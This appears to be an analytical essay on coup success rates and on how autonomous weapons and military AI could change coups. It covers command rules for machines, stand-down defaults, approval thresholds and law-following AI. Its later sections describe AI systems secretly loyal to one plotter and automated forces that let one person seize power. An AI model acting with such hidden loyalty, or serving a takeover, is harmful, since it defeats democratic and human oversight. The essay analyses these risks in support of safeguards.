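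*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 coup attempts by members of regular armed forces. It compares this list with five others, compiled by Powell and Thyne; Singh; De Bruin; Monty and Donna Marshall for the Center for Systemic Peace; and the Cline Center at the University of Illinois.

| List | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
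| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Cline Center, military coups only | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

The Marshalls' rate is the lowest, probably in part because their list includes some plots. Powell and Thyne checked 434 events from an earlier version of the Marshalls' list and rejected 124. In about 30 percent of the rejected events, nobody had openly moved to take power. A plot that the police uncover in advance can enter a list only as a failure, so including such plots lowers the success rate.

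For the same reason, Powell and Thyne excluded 167 alleged coups, most of them plots and rumours, across their fourteen sources. Counting these as failures would have lowered their success rate up to 2010 from 50 percent (227 of 457 attempts) to 36 percent (227 of 624).

The same choice affects the most recent worldwide count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent if we leave out the conspiracies and 41 percent if we include them. (These totals cover more kinds of coup than the military ones in the table, so the two Cline figures are not a trend.)

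How long the plotters must hold power makes less difference. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days instead of seven, because foreign reactions can still undo a coup in its second week. They count only six fewer successes than Powell and Thyne, although each list contains more than thirty events that the other leaves out.

Powell and Thyne still update their list. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a later total of 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and said they would code its outcome within a week. They also said that larger updates would soon revise the data substantially, so the exact totals are provisional.

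The success rate has varied over time, but usually on small numbers of attempts. In their original article, Powell and Thyne pointed to a spike, with 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 succeeding. If each attempt had an even chance, at least 12 of 18 would still succeed about one time in eight. Their list then grew by 18 attempts and 8 successes between 2010 and 2017. If they left the older entries unchanged, slightly less than half of the added attempts succeeded.

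### Insiders and outsiders

Albrecht and colleagues also classify an attempt as an elite-officer coup if its leader already belongs to the political elite, for example as defence minister, chief of staff, head of the air force or the republican guard, or member of a ruling military council. They call every other attempt a combat-officer coup, even if a general leads it, because many armies have promoted so many officers that high rank no longer implies political power.

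Two Egyptian coups illustrate the difference. In 1952 Colonel Nasser led a coup from outside the political elite, with General Naguib on his side, and Albrecht and colleagues code it as a combat-officer coup. When Nasser moved against Naguib in 1954, he was still a colonel but had become a member of the junta, and they code this as an elite-officer coup.

Elite officers succeeded in 146 of 191 coup attempts (76.4 percent) and combat officers in 83 of 286 (29 percent). The familiar figure of one half is an average that matches neither group's rate and depends on how many attempts each group makes.

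The mix of plotters also accounts for nearly all the differences in success rates between regions. The table shows how many of each region's attempts would have succeeded if each kind had succeeded at its worldwide rate, 76.4 or 29 percent.

| Region | Attempts | Share by combat officers | Success rate expected from the mix | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 66% | 45% | 46% |
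| Americas | 142 | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 62% | 47% | 47% |
| Asia | 62 | 45% | 55% | 56% |
| Europe | 15 | 60% | 48% | 27% |

Knowing who attacked the government is enough to predict each region's success rate within about two percentage points, except in Europe, which had only 15 attempts. This is a fairly easy test, because the regions' rates did not differ much. Still, if poor or badly run states were much easier to overthrow once an attempt had begun, we would expect some sign of it here, and there is almost none.

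### Rank, guns and access

Singh divides coups only by the plotters' rank. Of his 471 attempts, 197 fall in the middle and bottom groups, which run from colonels down to enlisted men. Sutton reports a high correlation between rank and success. Singh attributes the correlation to persuasion, and Albrecht and colleagues interpret their own figures the same way.

Sutton's objection that rank may only stand for firepower is serious, because the battle and coordination explanations both predict that generals will do better than sergeants. They differ more on generals and colonels. Singh describes the middle ranks as "the officers in charge of the actual fighting units". Tank crews, for example, take their orders from a colonel, while a chief of staff works in an office. If success depends on the force under a plotter's direct command, colonels should do at least as well as generals, but they do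 worse.

A general's power to order a colonel to move his tanks only partly supports the battle explanation, because the colonel has to obey. A colonel who receives an illegal order has to consider whether the other colonels will carry it out, so some of the general's firepower depends on what his subordinates expect of one another. How much is unclear, because some colonels obey out of habit without thinking about their colleagues.

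Elite officers may also win because they can reach the leader. They know where he will be, and some command his guards. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) uses new data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Matthews finds that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed, and that leaders with a separate presidential guard are less likely to be captured.

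This fits Luttwak's advice and Singh's theory equally well, because a captured president can neither command his defenders nor deny that he has fallen. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since some leaders are captured because their defenders have already given up.

The two kinds of coup also differ politically. An elite-officer coup often replaces one member of the ruling group with another, whereas a combat-officer coup threatens the whole group. A brigade commander who owes his post to the regime may not care much which of its generals is president. If the election explanation is right, elite officers would win because few people object to them.

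To separate these readings, researchers need coups in which the plotters' rank, government position and troops do not go together. Albrecht and colleagues found some when they compared their coding with De Bruin's: 49 combat-officer coups with a general among the plotters, and 40 elite-officer coups without one. If a general's rank makes a claim of victory believable, the 49 should have succeeded more often than other combat-officer coups. If government position matters instead of rank, the 40 should have succeeded about as often as other elite-officer coups. With a list of the units each plotter directly commanded at the start, researchers could make the same comparison for firepower.

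Even that would not establish the order of events. If a general with no troops wins, Singh's theory implies that the uncommitted units joined him after some sign that others were doing so, whereas on the election explanation they might have joined him without one. Only hour-by-hour accounts like those Singh collected in Ghana can show which happened.

### Countries where coups keep succeeding

Singh's other statistical result is that a coup attempt is more likely to succeed in a country where earlier ones did. He attributes this to officers' shared memory of past coups. But the same pattern would appear if some states were simply weak.

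Suppose that half of all countries are weak and half are strong, that coups succeed 70 percent of the time in weak countries and 30 percent in strong ones, and that past coups don't influence officers. After a successful coup, the country has a 70 percent chance of being weak, so the next attempt will succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. After a failed coup, the probability is 42 percent. An analyst might well attribute this 16-point gap to officers' memory of earlier coups, even though it comes entirely from the difference between weak and strong countries.

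Singh has a partial answer. Sutton notes that Singh's statistics include fixed effects, which in effect compare each country only with itself and so remove lasting differences between countries. That would remove the gap in the example. The method does not account for temporary weakness. If a state falls apart for ten years and then recovers, its successful coups will cluster in those ten years regardless of what its officers remember.

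A successful coup can also weaken the state. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, from the LSE, links a coup in the past five years to a rise of about ten percentage points in the predicted risk of another coup. It attributes this to past coups damaging institutions and making it easier for later plotters to coordinate.

A better test would use coup attempts whose outcome depended on an accident, such as the president happening to leave the palace an hour early. If later coups were more likely to succeed where the plotters had been lucky, weakness that predated the first attempt could not be the reason, because those countries were no weaker to begin with than the ones where the plotters were unlucky. Researchers would then have to examine how the effect fades. If it comes from officers' memories of the earlier coup, it should weaken as those officers retire, even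 if the state's institutions have not recovered.

Past coups affect whether new ones are attempted as well as whether they succeed. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, Singh found that attempts are more likely where a coup has succeeded before, where the country is poor, and where the government is neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. These conditions therefore affect which cases the success rates include, because we observe outcomes only for coups that somebody launched.

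### When plotters strike

People who expect to lose a coup have good reason not to start one. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes this point from the punishments, which sometimes extend to the plotters' families. It also notes how rare attempts are. The 491 since 1950 came in more than 12,000 country-years, about 4 percent. (A country-year is one country observed for one year.)

Capozza draws the stronger conclusion that the success rate measures how plotters weigh risk against reward and is no guide to the strength of the governments they attack. In his model, a core of plotters moves as soon as its prospects justify the risk of execution.

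A simple version takes a few lines. Let *G* be what the plotters gain if they win and *L* what they lose if they fail, both compared with doing nothing, and let *p* be their chance of winning. Launching the coup is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is above zero when *pG* + *pL* is greater than *L*, so the plotters should launch when

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If plotters would lose as much from failure as they would gain from success, they launch a coup once their chance of success passes one half. If they would lose three times as much as they would gain, they wait until it passes three quarters.

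Suppose that in many countries the plotters' chances rise slowly as discontent grows, and that they all launch a coup once their chances reach 50 percent. Half of the coups succeed. If every government then doubles its palace guard, plotters need more discontent to reach 50 percent, and fewer of them get there. Fewer coups occur, but half still succeed. Capozza argues that this is why the success rate stays near one half even as the number of attempts falls sharply.

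This works only if the rule holds quite exactly. If the odds jump instead of rising gradually, plotters will often launch well above their minimum. If their minimum is 50 percent and the odds at each opportunity are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the coups they launch will succeed 75 percent of the time. With the same minimum, plotters who overrate their chances by ten points will launch when their true odds are 40 percent. Those who expect better odds next month may wait even after passing the minimum, if they think nobody will discover them.

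Fear of arrest has the opposite effect. If plotters expect to lose *S* by doing nothing, because the president is about to purge them, they compare the coup with −*S* instead of zero, and the rule becomes *p* > (*L* − *S*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* and *L* both equal to 1 and *S* equal to 0.5, they will launch at any chance of success above one in four. This may be one reason for Capozza's conclusion that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them, since loyalty is no longer the safe choice when loyal officers are as likely to be shot as disloyal ones.

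### What the launch rule implies about rank

Capozza also says that the success rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. The battle explanation does not easily account for this, but the launch rule might. A plotter who could not fight his way out if his colleagues refused to follow him will presumably wait until he is nearly sure that they will.

We can use the rule to estimate *L*/*G* from the success rates reported by Albrecht and colleagues. If a group launches exactly at its minimum probability of success, *L*/*G* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). The 76.4 percent success rate for elite officers then implies that they would lose about 3.2 times as much from failure as they would gain from success. For combat officers, who succeeded 29 percent of the time, the implied gain is about 2.4 times the loss.

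Nobody has measured *G* and *L* here. They are calculated from the success rates they are supposed to explain, and any success rate would have produced some ratio. The numbers are still believable, because a chief of staff already has power and would gain much less by becoming president than a captain would by seizing the state. On this reading, the difference between 76 and 29 percent arises because captains accept worse odds, not because generals are more persuasive.

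Generals may also be better at finding out their odds. In a hypothetical example, generals and captains each plan 100 coups, and 30 in each group would succeed if launched. The generals can sound out their colleagues, so they drop 60 of their 70 hopeless plots. The captains cannot ask anyone safely, so they launch all 100. The generals' recorded success rate is then 75 percent (30 of 40) and the captains' is 30 percent, although the two groups were equally able to overthrow a government. These rates are close to the real ones.

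This would only partly undermine Singh's argument. Generals would still owe their high success rate to coordination, through private meetings where each learns what the others will do. But that coordination would have happened before the coup, a period the datasets don't cover. Lists that include plots could help if they recorded the rank of plotters who gave up as well as of those who went ahead.

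Changes in punishment offer a cleaner test. In the global game, harsher punishment for joining lowers the tipping point, so the success rate falls if the same coups are attempted. Under the launch rule, harsher punishment deters weaker plots, so the success rate rises. A researcher could compare success rates in countries before and after they began executing failed plotters, provided that the change was not a response to an unusually dangerous plot.

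Under the rule, facts that plotters know beforehand should affect the success rate only through *G* and *L*, because plotters have already allowed for them in choosing their moment. Surprises, such as a president's escape or an unexpected broadcast, can still decide the outcome, so they can predict failure without contradicting Capozza. Singh's link between past and present success is harder for Capozza to explain, because every plotter knows how the last coup ended. Capozza could reply that where coups are common, a winner expects to be overthrown soon himself, which lowers *G* and makes plotters wait for better odds.

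### Estimating the game from coup data

Baker and colleagues start from nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, whether an attempt occurs depends only on whether the average benefit of overthrowing the government is positive, and the government's strength matters only once the attempt is under way. Potential participants then play the global game, and each joins if he thinks the chance of success is above *k*/(*b* + *k*), where *b* is the benefit and *k* the loss from failure. This is the launch rule applied to the followers instead of the plotters.

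They apply the model to Cline Center data for 1950 to 2021, covering 10,764 country-years. Coups succeeded in 376 of these and were attempted without success in another 463, so the success rate is 45 percent. Data on income, growth, population, democracy and other conditions are missing for many countries, and their main estimates use only 5,076 country-years with 398 attempts. They measure each condition in the year before, so that a coup cannot have caused it.

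The model has separate equations for the benefit of a coup and the strength of the government. To tell the two apart, Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing, meaning arrangements such as rival armed units that make a coup harder, affects only strength. They find clear evidence that the benefit of a coup is lower in countries that are richer, growing faster, more democratic, or longer under the same regime. Protests increase the benefit.

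The results for strength are much poorer. In their simpler model, income, growth, democracy and the age of the regime have no detectable effect on it. Population growth is associated with stronger governments, for unclear reasons, and coup-proofing with weaker ones. Baker and colleagues sensibly suggest that governments in danger adopt more coup-proofing. If so, the variable meant to identify strength is partly a sign of weakness. We still lack an independent measure that could distinguish Singh's account from a global game.

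They simulate what would have happened under different conditions. Raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between countries, cuts the number of attempts by about 7 percent. Raising coup-proofing by the same amount increases the successes from 173 to about 200. The number of attempts stays at 398 by assumption, because the model does not let plotters respond to strength.

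Baker and colleagues use a further equation to estimate how accurate the participants' private information is. This requires knowing how many people joined each coup, which hardly any dataset records, so they assume more than 90 percent participation in coups labelled popular in the data and less than 10 percent in those labelled conspiratorial.

| Size of the attempt | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
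|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (conspiratorial) | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| In between | 254 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong (popular) | 11 | 71 | 87% |

The apparent link between participation and success may partly reflect how the cases are classified. The Cline Center counts conspiracies separately from realized and attempted coups. If the 198 weak cases are those conspiracies, none of them could have succeeded by definition, so the bottom of the scale is no evidence about participation. Without them, the success rate in the sample would be 59 percent. The label "popular" has a similar problem, since observers may be more likely to apply it to a coup that won.

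From this table, Baker and colleagues estimate that the typical error in private information is about 1.0 without country characteristics in the model and about 1.75 with them. Both are below 2.5, the level above which the model could have several equilibria. When their last simulation gives participants more reliable information, the success rate hardly changes, but the number of strong coups that fail drops from three to about one, which is very few cases to learn from.

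Their estimates also imply how often other people's choices could matter. In the version without country characteristics, the government's strength in an attempt is 0.07 on average with a spread of 1. In about 47 percent of attempts, strength is zero or less and the government falls however many people join. In about 18 percent, strength is above 1 and the government survives however many join. The outcome depends on how many people join in the remaining 35 percent or so. But Baker and colleagues set the spread at 1 for convenience, and this choice affects the result because the share of people joining can only run from 0 to 1. With a smaller spread, the outcome would depend on how many people join in a larger share of attempts.

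The model assumes that coups are coordination games, so its estimates cannot show that they are. A battle model in which strength meant loyal troops might fit the successes and failures just as well. Baker and colleagues also assume that the unobserved factors that tempt plotters are unrelated to those that weaken the government. Capozza argues that the two are closely related, because plotters wait for weakness. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses a double probit, a pair of equations for coup attempts and coup success, which can allow for such a relationship.

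Coup attempts have become rarer while their success rate has stayed fairly stable, and both 2026 papers offer explanations. Baker and colleagues argue that the main reason is that coups have become less worthwhile. They estimate that the benefit of a coup has fallen steadily over the years, even after allowing for income and democracy. Capozza argues that governments could have become much harder to overthrow without any change in the success rate, because plotters would have waited for better moments.

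The two accounts lead to different predictions for a country whose government suddenly becomes stronger for outside reasons, such as an ally stationing troops near the capital. If plotters ignore the government's strength, as Baker and colleagues assume, they should keep trying at the same rate and fail more often. If Capozza is right, most plotters should stop trying, and the few who still try should succeed about as often as before.

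## Which decisions machines take over, and whose orders they follow

Every explanation of coups so far depends on armed people who can refuse an order, delay it or change sides. Even allied troops stationed near a capital have a commander who can decide not to help. Armed forces are now handing some of their work to machines run by artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks that used to need human judgment. The effect on coups depends on which decisions the machines take over and whose orders they follow when two people claim command.

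### What it means to replace a soldier

A soldier who flies a drone from a bunker is safer than one in a trench, but he can refuse an order just as easily. In a coup, a machine replaces him only if it carries out orders that he could have refused, delayed or turned against the person who gave them. An automated force consists of armed units with no soldiers who could do any of these things.

Most armies that use drones are far from full autonomy, in which no soldier acts on an order. Under remote operation, a person steers each weapon from a distance and decides when it fires. Under supervised autonomy, the machines find and attack targets themselves while one person watches many of them and can stop them. The table shows who could still obstruct an order at each level.

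| | Remote operation | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Each can refuse to use his own weapon | A few people can stop many weapons, if they step in | None left |
| Commanders | Every level that passes on the order | Fewer levels | Only those whose orders the machines accept |
| Maintainers | Can stop charging, arming and repairing | The same | The same |
| Suppliers | Can withhold parts and updates | Can also withdraw AI services the weapons need | The same |
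| Developers | Little influence | Can decide beforehand what the software refuses | The same, with no operator to correct a mistake |

The men of Burma Camp held up the Ghanaian plotters for several hours in 1981, mostly by not responding. A drone's remote operator can also obstruct an order this way, because the drone stays on the ground if he does nothing. Under supervised autonomy, the machines carry on unless the supervisor stops them, so he can obstruct the order only by openly disobeying it.

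Plotters would also need to win over far fewer people. If 100 supervisors with 20 machines each replace a brigade of 2,000 soldiers, the number who could refuse falls by 95 percent. Those supervisors may also have little time to think. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

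Maintainers would be the last soldiers near a fully autonomous unit. If they refused to charge or repair the machines, the force would weaken over days or weeks. A coup takes hours, so their refusal would matter mainly if it started beforehand. Withholding parts is just as slow, but a supplier who can switch off a service the weapons need could intervene at once. Developers make their choice earliest, perhaps years before the coup and without knowing who will give the orders.

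The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further help. An operator-supervised weapon does the same, but an operator can intervene.

In a coup, who activates a weapon matters more than who selects its targets. An officer can refuse to launch a swarm of drones that will choose its own targets, so a weapon that the directive classes as autonomous may still need a person's cooperation.

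However, that officer may be approving more than he realises. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that launches drones at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before they arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. An officer who ordered machines to clear a square in a capital might have just as little say in what they did after the crowd ran into the side streets.

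Automation can also replace people who never touch a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that governments should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in itself. Such software does the work of staff officers, who can also obstruct a coup because plotters need people to plan the operation and pass on orders.

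### How far armed forces had gone by late 2026

Most of the drones in the war in Ukraine have had human pilots. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled close to them. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. The next month a Ukrainian assault brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots. In both cases, people who could have refused controlled the machines from a distance.

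Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. Tan points out that a weapon's level of autonomy depends on the rules for its use as well as on what it can do. An army could therefore move from remote operation to nearly full autonomy by changing its rules, without buying new machines. Counting an army's robots is a poor way to judge the risk of a coup unless one also knows the orders that govern them.

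American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that many people wrongly believe the Pentagon's directive bans certain weapons. The directive only requires extra review for the more autonomous ones. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define them, and in 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate. Tan's reading in July 2026 was that the United States did not authorise the deployment of offensive fully autonomous weapons. Nobody had reported that it was deploying them, but the Pentagon had not directly denied it.

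The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains President Trump's June order that the Pentagon update the directive within 90 days, by early September. The definitions above come from the earlier version. Trump also told the national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. If they succeed, suppliers will lose their only quick way of obstructing an order.

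A Senate committee took a partly different approach the same month. Its draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. The senators were concerned with accidents and the laws of war, but the same features would also keep someone in a position to stop an illegal order. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it would make a testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

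On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) and would have four-star rank (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two weeks later, Hegseth said that each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

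The stated aim was to fix a purchasing system that could not keep up with the technology. If the command also directed the machines in operations, one general would have authority over units that soldiers in several chains of command now control.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, made the clearest attempt by a developer to refuse certain military uses in advance. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.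 On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of Hegseth's two designations and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

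Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The dispute was about who may refuse such uses, which matters for coups even though neither side was arguing about them. If companies can limit how an army uses its weapons, a president who wants to turn those weapons on his own country faces one more obstacle. But such a company would also have power over the armed forces without being elected, and it could use that power against a lawful government too.

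Allowing "any lawful use" would remove the company's own limits and leave only legal ones. Someone would still have to decide what was lawful, which is often disputed during a coup.

### Four rules for disputed command

The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes to achieve a lawful objective. In a coup, both sides claim to be that succession. A human officer can choose between them during the coup, based on conscience or a guess about who will win, but somebody has to give a machine a rule beforehand. Under that rule, the machine could obey a named commander, stand down, wait for several approvals, or obey the law.

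Real systems would probably mix these rules, but each is easier to judge alone. The table assumes that the named commander is the president.

| Rule | Elite-officer coup | Combat-officer coup | Self-coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a named commander | Plotters must capture or replace the president | The same | The machines serve the leader |
| Stand down | Helps plotters who have any other force | The same | The leader cannot use the machines, but they do not stop him |
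| Several approvals | Depends on how many approvers the generals control | Plotters cannot use the machines but may block them | Depends on who appoints the approvers |
| Obey the law | Works unless the takeover looks legal | Works best here | Depends on who judges legality |

### Obeying a named commander

If the machines obey only the president, neither a general nor a captain can order them against him, so both would do better to capture him. Matthews found that plotters who capture the leader already succeed more often. Capture would help them even more if the whole army would follow an order he gave at gunpoint. If the machines obey the chief of staff instead, an elite-officer coup may need only that one officer.

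Commanders also die and fall ill, so the rule needs a line of succession, which plotters can exploit. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, who was one of them, had taken over his duties. Machines ordered to obey the president, or the vice president if the president could not serve, would have obeyed Yanayev unless they could check whether Gorbachev was really ill.

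A rule that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief would give a president the force he needs for a self-coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes how the United States might adopt such a rule. During a period of tension with China, a president insists on it, arguing that nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether its orders are legal. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president would probably get little help from them in a self-coup. Davidson thinks robots loyal only to the president would plainly violate the purpose of the Constitution, but he is not confident that its text rules them out.

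Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats singular loyalty, meaning obedience to one person above law and institutions, as a distinct cause of coups.

### Ten percent and ninety percent

A coup could succeed if engineers tried to stay neutral by programming the machines to do nothing until people had settled who was in charge. Davidson gives the example of a plotter who has the secret loyalty of 10 percent of the force, while the other 90 percent default to inaction in any constitutional crisis. He thinks 10 percent would be enough, because nothing would stop those machines from taking whatever the plotter wanted.

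Suppose a plotter controls ten of a force's 100 equal machines. If the other 90 fight for the government, he is outnumbered nine to one. If they stand down, he has ten machines and the government has none. In Tyson and Smith's model, the share of defenders who actively support the government falls to zero, so the government can survive only a rebellion that it could withstand without them.

If 11 of the 90 machines, about 12 percent, kept defending the government, it would again have more machines than the plotter. Numbers are a crude measure, as the small coups in Gabon and Dahomey showed, and the 11 would have to be in the right places. Still, a state could exempt the machines that guard the parliament, the president and the broadcasters from the order to stand down. It would then have to decide who commands those machines, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

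If the machines stop whenever there is a serious rival claim to power, plotters could also disable the president's defences by announcing a takeover on television, without convincing a single officer. In Benin in December 2025, the Republican Guard drove the plotters away from President Talon's residence. An automated guard with orders to stand down in a dispute might have let them in if they had made their broadcast first.

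Machines that stand down do more good in a self-coup, because the leader cannot send them against a crowd. Soldiers' refusals to act against protesters helped bring down Madagascar's president in 2025. But many self-coups need little military force. A leader who controls the police and the ministries can ignore a court ruling while the army stays in its barracks.

In one variant, the machines keep following the last orders they received before the dispute. This protects a government from a surprise attack, since the guards stay at their posts, but it also protects a leader who has already surrounded the parliament. Whichever version the designers choose, they settle in advance whom the force will help. Davidson argues that they cannot avoid this. Today, he says, a struggle for power decides how a constitutional crisis ends, but an automated army has to be given some answer before the struggle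 starts.

The example also complicates one of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. How much is enough depends on what the rest of the force would do. Control of 10 percent would be far more than enough if the rest would stand down, but too little if it would resist.

### Several approvals

A state could require several people to approve any use of the machines. If an order needs three of five approvers, plotters must win over three people to use the force and three to block its use. If it needs four, they must win over four people to use the force but only two to block it. In general, if *k* of *n* approvers must agree, it takes *k* people to use the machines and *n* − *k* + 1 to stop them. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of approvers, requiring more approvals makes the machines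 harder to misuse but easier to disable.

A paralysed force has in effect stood down, so plotters who control some soldiers or police may need only the smaller number of people it takes to paralyse the machines. A state could require fewer approvals to defend the parliament than to send machines into the streets, but plotters tend to describe their attacks as defence. The Japanese rebels of 1936, for example, said they were freeing the emperor.

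If all five approvers are generals, an elite-officer coup looks much like the one that removed Acheampong in 1978, in which a few commanders agreed among themselves. Including judges or legislators among the approvers would make this harder, because combat officers would have to reach agreement with people they hardly know, or seize enough of them to block the government. In a self-coup, the main risk is that the leader gradually appoints supporters to the panel, as Davidson describes leaders doing with courts and legislatures.

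Machines could supply some of the approvals. Davidson suggests that one company's AI might control each robot while a rival company's AI could shut it down. This makes a secret takeover of the robots less likely, because the second system can stop the first if the first is secretly loyal to a plotter. But if the second is the disloyal one, it can switch off robots that are defending the government, and the plotter then needs only a small force of his own.

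### Obeying the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, to refuse illegal actions even when serving their users. The agents would above all refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Lawyers and programmers had earlier imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because current AI can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. Davidson and colleagues likewise recommend that developers require their AI systems to follow the law.

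Many countries already have a similar rule for soldiers, who must refuse manifestly illegal orders. Machines with the same duty would be no use to a lieutenant who ordered them to storm the palace, and little use to a general who gave the same order.

Refusing illegal orders may not be enough to protect the government, though. If the president is a prisoner and nobody with lawful authority is giving orders, machines that only refuse illegal ones will stay where they are, like the 90 percent in Davidson's example. They would also need a duty to defend the government, which would require them to use force based on their own judgment of who the government is. That is a much more dangerous power to give a machine than the power to refuse orders.

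Deciding when a machine should stop obeying a leader is hardest in a self-coup, which may not become illegal at any one moment. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about when a machine should have stopped obeying Khaled el-Azm, Syria's prime minister in 1962.

Courts are too slow to help in a coup, when officers have only hours. Anthropic's lawsuits concerned a peacetime purchasing decision, yet after more than half a year the judges had reached conflicting results and the company was still seeking a rehearing. The legal basis of even settled institutions can be unclear. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, says he is only 90 percent sure that the United States Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

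Davidson suggests that the machines could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, judges who had joined the coup could make it legal. He accepts that "good faith" is vague but expects AI to cope with vague terms about as well as people do.

Predicting a court's ruling can require predicting who will win. In 1958, weeks after a coup in Pakistan, the country's Supreme Court held that a successful coup creates its own legality. To predict that ruling correctly, machines would have had to predict whether the coup would succeed. They would then have obeyed whoever they expected to win, bandwagoning just as Singh says officers do. To prevent this, designers could make the machines follow the law as it stood before the dispute began.

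AI that always obeyed the law would make the existing order very hard to change, whether or not that order deserved to last. The Ghanaian government that loyal officers rescued in 1967 had itself come to power in a coup. Filan points out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and asks whether AI that obeys the law would prevent such healthy changes. Davidson had previously thought a sensible version of the rule would leave enough room for legal change, but he concedes that in practice it might lock in too much. He suggests that the letter of the law should perhaps not always decide the hardest cases. Machines would then need to judge what is best for the country, as coup plotters usually claim to have done.

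## The argument that automation removes the need for coordination

Plotters in an ordinary army cannot be sure who will obey them, and much of what they do during a coup serves to win over people they are unsure of. Machines that already answer to the plotter need no winning over. Davidson and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that a single person might one day carry out a coup without support from any other human being. They did not number the steps of their argument or discuss success rates, but it comes to this:

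1. What officers expect of one another decides who wins a coup.
2. Those expectations matter because force lies with many people, each of whom can refuse an order.
3. Designers can make an automated force answer to one person or a few.
4. A person with such a force does not have to persuade anyone.

If all four statements are true, the historical success rate of about one half is a poor guide to coups with automated forces, because it measures how often plotters won over people whom plotters with such forces could ignore.

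Singh is one source of the argument. Davidson and colleagues cite him for the claim that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. They also cite him for the point that coups often succeed because they seem bound to succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explained Singh's theory at length and called it "fairly compelling".

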